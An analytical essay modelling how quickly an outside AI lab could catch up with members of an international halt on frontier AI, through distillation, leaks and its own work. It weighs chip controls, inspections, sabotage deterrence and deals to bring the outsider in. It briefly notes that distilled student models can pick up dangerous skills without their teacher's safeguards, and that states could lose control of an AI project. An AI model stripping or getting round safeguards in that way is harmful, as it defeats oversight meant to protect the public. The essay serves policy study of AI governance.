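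In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country improves its technology faster the further it is behind the best available, because it has more to copy. Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel later added the country's own inventions to the account. For an outside lab, the combined idea is

outsider's progress per year = *h* + *k* × gap

The gap is the members' score minus the outsider's, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The outsider gains *h* points a year from its own work, and *k* is the strength of the leakage. If the members gain *g* points a year, the gap settles at (*g* − *h*) / *k*, where the outsider gains points as fast as they do.

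Let *g* be 15 points a year, close to scaling01's estimate for OpenAI's models. The other two values, *h* = 7.5 and *k* = 1.5, are invented for illustration. The gap then settles at 5 points, where the outsider gains 7.5 points a year from its own work and another 7.5 from leaks, matching the members' 15. The members take four months to gain 5 points, which is within the range of the measured lags.

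Now suppose that the members cut the leakage by 90%, to *k* = 0.15. If they keep advancing, the gap begins to grow. If they instead halt at the moment they make the cut, the outsider draws level after

12 × ln(1 + *k* × gap / *h*) / *k* months

| | Channels open | Leakage cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after one year, members advancing | 5 points | 11.3 points |
| Gap after two years, members advancing | 5 points | 16.7 points |
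| Time for the outsider to draw level, members halted | 5.5 months | 7.6 months |

If the members keep advancing, the cut more than doubles the gap in a year and lengthens the lag from four months to nine. They keep producing new things to copy, so closing the channels deprives the outsider of something every month. If the members halt, the same cut gains them only two months, because the outsider has only 5 points left to copy and could cover those in eight months without any leakage.

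Even the 5.5 months is longer than the four-month lag an observer would have measured before the halt, because the outsider was moving at 15 points a year while it had plenty to copy and slows towards 7.5 as the gap closes. This is the difference scaling01 draws between looking backward and looking forward.

Once an outsider has caught up with the members, leaks no longer help it, but it can pull ahead through its own work. A year later it would lead them by 7.5 points on Epoch AI's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

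If the members cut the leakage a year before they halt, the outsider is 11.3 points behind when the halt begins and needs 16 months to catch up, compared with fewer than eight months if they wait until the halt begins. So a government that expects to agree to a halt one day has a good reason to close the channels early.

During a halt, restricting the outsider's own work is more effective than restricting leaks. If chip controls halved *h* to 3.75 and the channels stayed open, the outsider would catch up in 8.8 months. If leakage were cut as well, catching up would take 14.6 months. In both cases, the chip controls would also halve the rate at which the outsider pulled ahead afterwards.

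A 90% cut in all leakage is optimistic. If members stopped most distillation but nothing else, as in the earlier example, *k* would fall to about 0.83. If the members kept advancing, the gap would settle near 9 points, a lag of about seven months. If they halted, the outsider would catch up in 6.4 months, less than one month later than with the channels fully open.

### How far the results depend on the invented values

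The next table shows other values. In each row, *h* and *k* fit the starting gap, so a lab with these values would have stayed that far behind members advancing at 15 points a year.

| Starting gap | *h* | *k* | Gap a year after a 90% cut, members advancing | Months to draw level after a halt, channels open | Months to draw level after a halt, 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 2.4 | 14.6 points | 8.0 | 16.8 |
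| 5 points | 7.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 points | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 points | 12 | 0.6 | 7.6 points | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 10 points | 7.5 | 0.75 | 16.5 points | 11.1 | 15.2 |

The three rows that start at 5 points describe very different labs with the same four-month lag. If a lab gets most of its progress from leaks, closing the channels doubles the time it takes to catch up during a halt. If it does most of the work itself, closing them adds only about two weeks. A government cannot tell from the measured lag which kind of lab it faces. Assessing how much computing power and how many experienced researchers the lab has would take more work but be more useful, because these determine what it could do alone.

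The last row uses a larger gap because *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A larger gap makes a halt last longer in every case, but closing the channels at the start of the halt still adds only four months.

The model leaves out several things that could matter more than the choice of values. One is that leakage may weaken when the follower is too far behind to use what it sees, a possibility that Benhabib and Spiegel considered for countries. This can also happen in distillation, where a student model sometimes learns less from a much stronger teacher. If so, closing the channels early would help more than the table shows.

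Other omissions make containment look easier than it is. A halt would free many of the members' researchers to join outside labs, so *k* could rise when the members wanted it to fall. A thief who copied a member's weights would close the whole gap in a day, which no value of *k* can represent.

### What the draft agreement does about non-members

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed their draft agreement for a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

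The draft concentrates on chips, and the model's results support that choice for a halt. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent chips in member states, but inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues mention bans on non-members renting chips or using members' AI models through an API only as steps that members could add later. In the model, an API ban that began with the halt would gain a month or two at most, so leaving it optional is defensible.

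The research rules are stricter. Members would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They would also have to stop their citizens from publishing, teaching, funding or supervising it elsewhere. Officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in companies that used to do such research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Tracking a few hundred people is feasible, but keeping them all from moving abroad or talking would be much harder. The draft's commentary cites the programme that paid salaries to former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent, but its text offers AI researchers nothing similar.

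If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, left and built them too. The world has survived those exceptions, but they argue that it might not survive one superintelligence.

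The argument depends on how likely one thinks that catastrophe is, and many governments will judge it less likely. The legal basis is also disputed. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not count a training run as one. A threat to bomb data centres is far less credible against a non-member with nuclear weapons.

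The withdrawal rules make the problem worse for members. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which it must give up its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable. In most rows of the table, an outsider catches up before the notice period ends. So a member that sees an outsider catching up cannot lawfully resume its own development in time. It can only pressure or force the outsider to stop, or break the agreement.

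### What *Superintelligence Strategy* does instead

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival great power to steal some secrets, and they rely on the threat of sabotage, rather than on closing the channels, to contain it. If any state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

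The proposed non-proliferation measures are for terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would license sales of the best chips, inspect where they end up and equip them to shut down if someone moves them to an unauthorised country. Companies would protect model weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group or an employee who wants to publish them for ideological reasons. States would also agree not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

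This plan is more realistic about security than one that requires every lab to resist every spy. It also closes a channel that the draft agreement treats more lightly, since one open-weight release gives every outside lab another model to distill from. But it offers little against an outsider between the two groups, such as a lab in a mid-sized country with a few thousand chips and good engineers. That lab is too capable to be stopped by measures aimed at terrorists, and its project may look too small for a great power to risk attacking. Sabotage also works better against a huge training run than against a stolen model running on a few dozen chips.

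Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt as ineffective because each side would fear the other's secret work. Scher and colleagues largely agree, which is why so much of their draft deals with verification, but that verification could itself leak secrets.

### Channels that an agreement would open

Under the draft, a lab planning a training run above 10²² operations would show all its code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in person. They could not take away storage devices, which protects the data, but a training method may be only one sentence long, short enough for an inspector to remember. The technical body would also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments.

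Members might accept leaks to one another while they are all under the same limits, but they would regret those leaks if one member later withdrew. An outside lab could try to recruit an inspector, who may have seen inside several companies, while most company employees have seen inside only their own. Inspections can also be a cover for spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

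The draft's list of approved training techniques is a less obvious source of leaks. Members would have to follow it in any training run large enough to need approval, so thousands of engineers would need to read it. An outside lab that obtained the list would learn which methods work well enough to include. The damage would probably be modest, because the list would contain older methods and leave out the most dangerous ones.

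Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect labs. Such a system would examine a lab's code on site, report only whether the lab had followed the rules, and retain nothing. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust a program that either might have tampered with.

Shared research could leak more than inspection because its purpose is to spread knowledge. In the early stages of their plan, Scher and colleagues would have states pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without a full programme of their own. The best-known precedent is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States declassified a great deal of nuclear research, trained foreign scientists and helped other countries build research reactors. In return, recipients promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes.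 The International Atomic Energy Agency, which now inspects nuclear sites around the world, grew out of the same proposal.

India shows what could go wrong. Canada supplied it with a research reactor that started up in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel with a chemical process the Americans had declassified, and used the plutonium in a nuclear explosion in 1974. India insisted that the explosion was peaceful and that it had therefore kept its promise of peaceful use.

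Scholars disagree about whether India was typical. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get nuclear weapons, partly because those programmes expose them to inspection and sanctions. Both could be right, since help makes a weapon easier to build, but a country that tries to build one risks losing that help.

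Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Building a bomb from a power reactor program takes considerable further work, whereas a method for training a better medical assistant may, without any changes, also train a model that is better at hacking. Members of an agreement could reduce this risk by sharing finished services, such as access to a medical model that runs in a member state, while withholding the training methods.

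### Bringing the outsider in

Members could also try to persuade the outsider to join. The draft's main incentive is that only members may buy AI chips freely. A state might join to get chips, build up its industry and then leave, as North Korea left the NPT in 2003. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict chip-making machines more tightly than chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Even members would need the consent of both the United States and China to transfer these machines to each other.

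Some governments cannot or will not sign. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI. This could also suit a government that was willing to limit its labs but did not want to be seen joining an agreement led by Washington and Beijing.

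In a narrower bargain, members could let an outside lab use their best models or rent monitored chips if it limited its own training and let inspectors check. Suppose that, in the model, this doubles the leakage (*k*) and halves the outsider's own work (*h*). If the members keep advancing, their lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.75. If they halt, the outsider catches up in 6.4 months instead of 5.5, then moves ahead at half the speed it would have without the deal. If it stopped its own frontier work entirely, it would keep getting closer to the halted members but never pass them.

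Such a deal therefore makes more sense during a halt than a race. Members who have stopped lose little when an outsider reaches their level, provided it stops there too. They should offer access they can withdraw, such as an account for a model on their own servers, because they could not take back chips or weights if the outsider broke its promise.

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea was a bargain of this kind. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors that were less suitable for making weapons. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. By then the reactors were years behind schedule. Inspectors could confirm that the plutonium plant was idle, but they could learn little from this about a programme at another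 site. An AI deal would have the same weakness, because a lab can declare one data centre and train models in an undeclared one.

### Tolerating some distillation

Xu suggests that letting some distillation continue may help keep a competitor behind. He argues that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, but further reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher. Copying may still keep a lab behind if it leads the lab to neglect its own research, as East Germany's industries seem to have done when they received stolen technology.

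Suppose that losing 90% of the leakage pushes a lab to do more of its own work. In the model, if *h* rises by roughly 40%, from 7.5 to about 10.4, the lab catches up after a halt as quickly as it would have with the channels open. With any larger increase, closing the channels lets it catch up sooner. If the members keep advancing instead, closing the channels still helps, because the gap grows to about 8.5 points after a year even with the lab's extra effort.

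Nobody has measured whether Chinese labs respond this way. An increase of 40% would be hard for a lab that is already short of chips, which weakens the argument for tolerance. Under tolerance, student AIs can also pick up a teacher's dangerous skills without its safeguards, a risk that the model doesn't include.

A better reason to leave some accounts open is that members can learn from them, as Anthropic says it did from MiniMax's. Inspectors would have no right to enter a non-member's data centres, so the requests its labs sent to members' models would be one of the few signs of what they were working on. A provider could limit how much a suspicious account collects and keep watching it, instead of closing it and waiting for the lab to return under another name.
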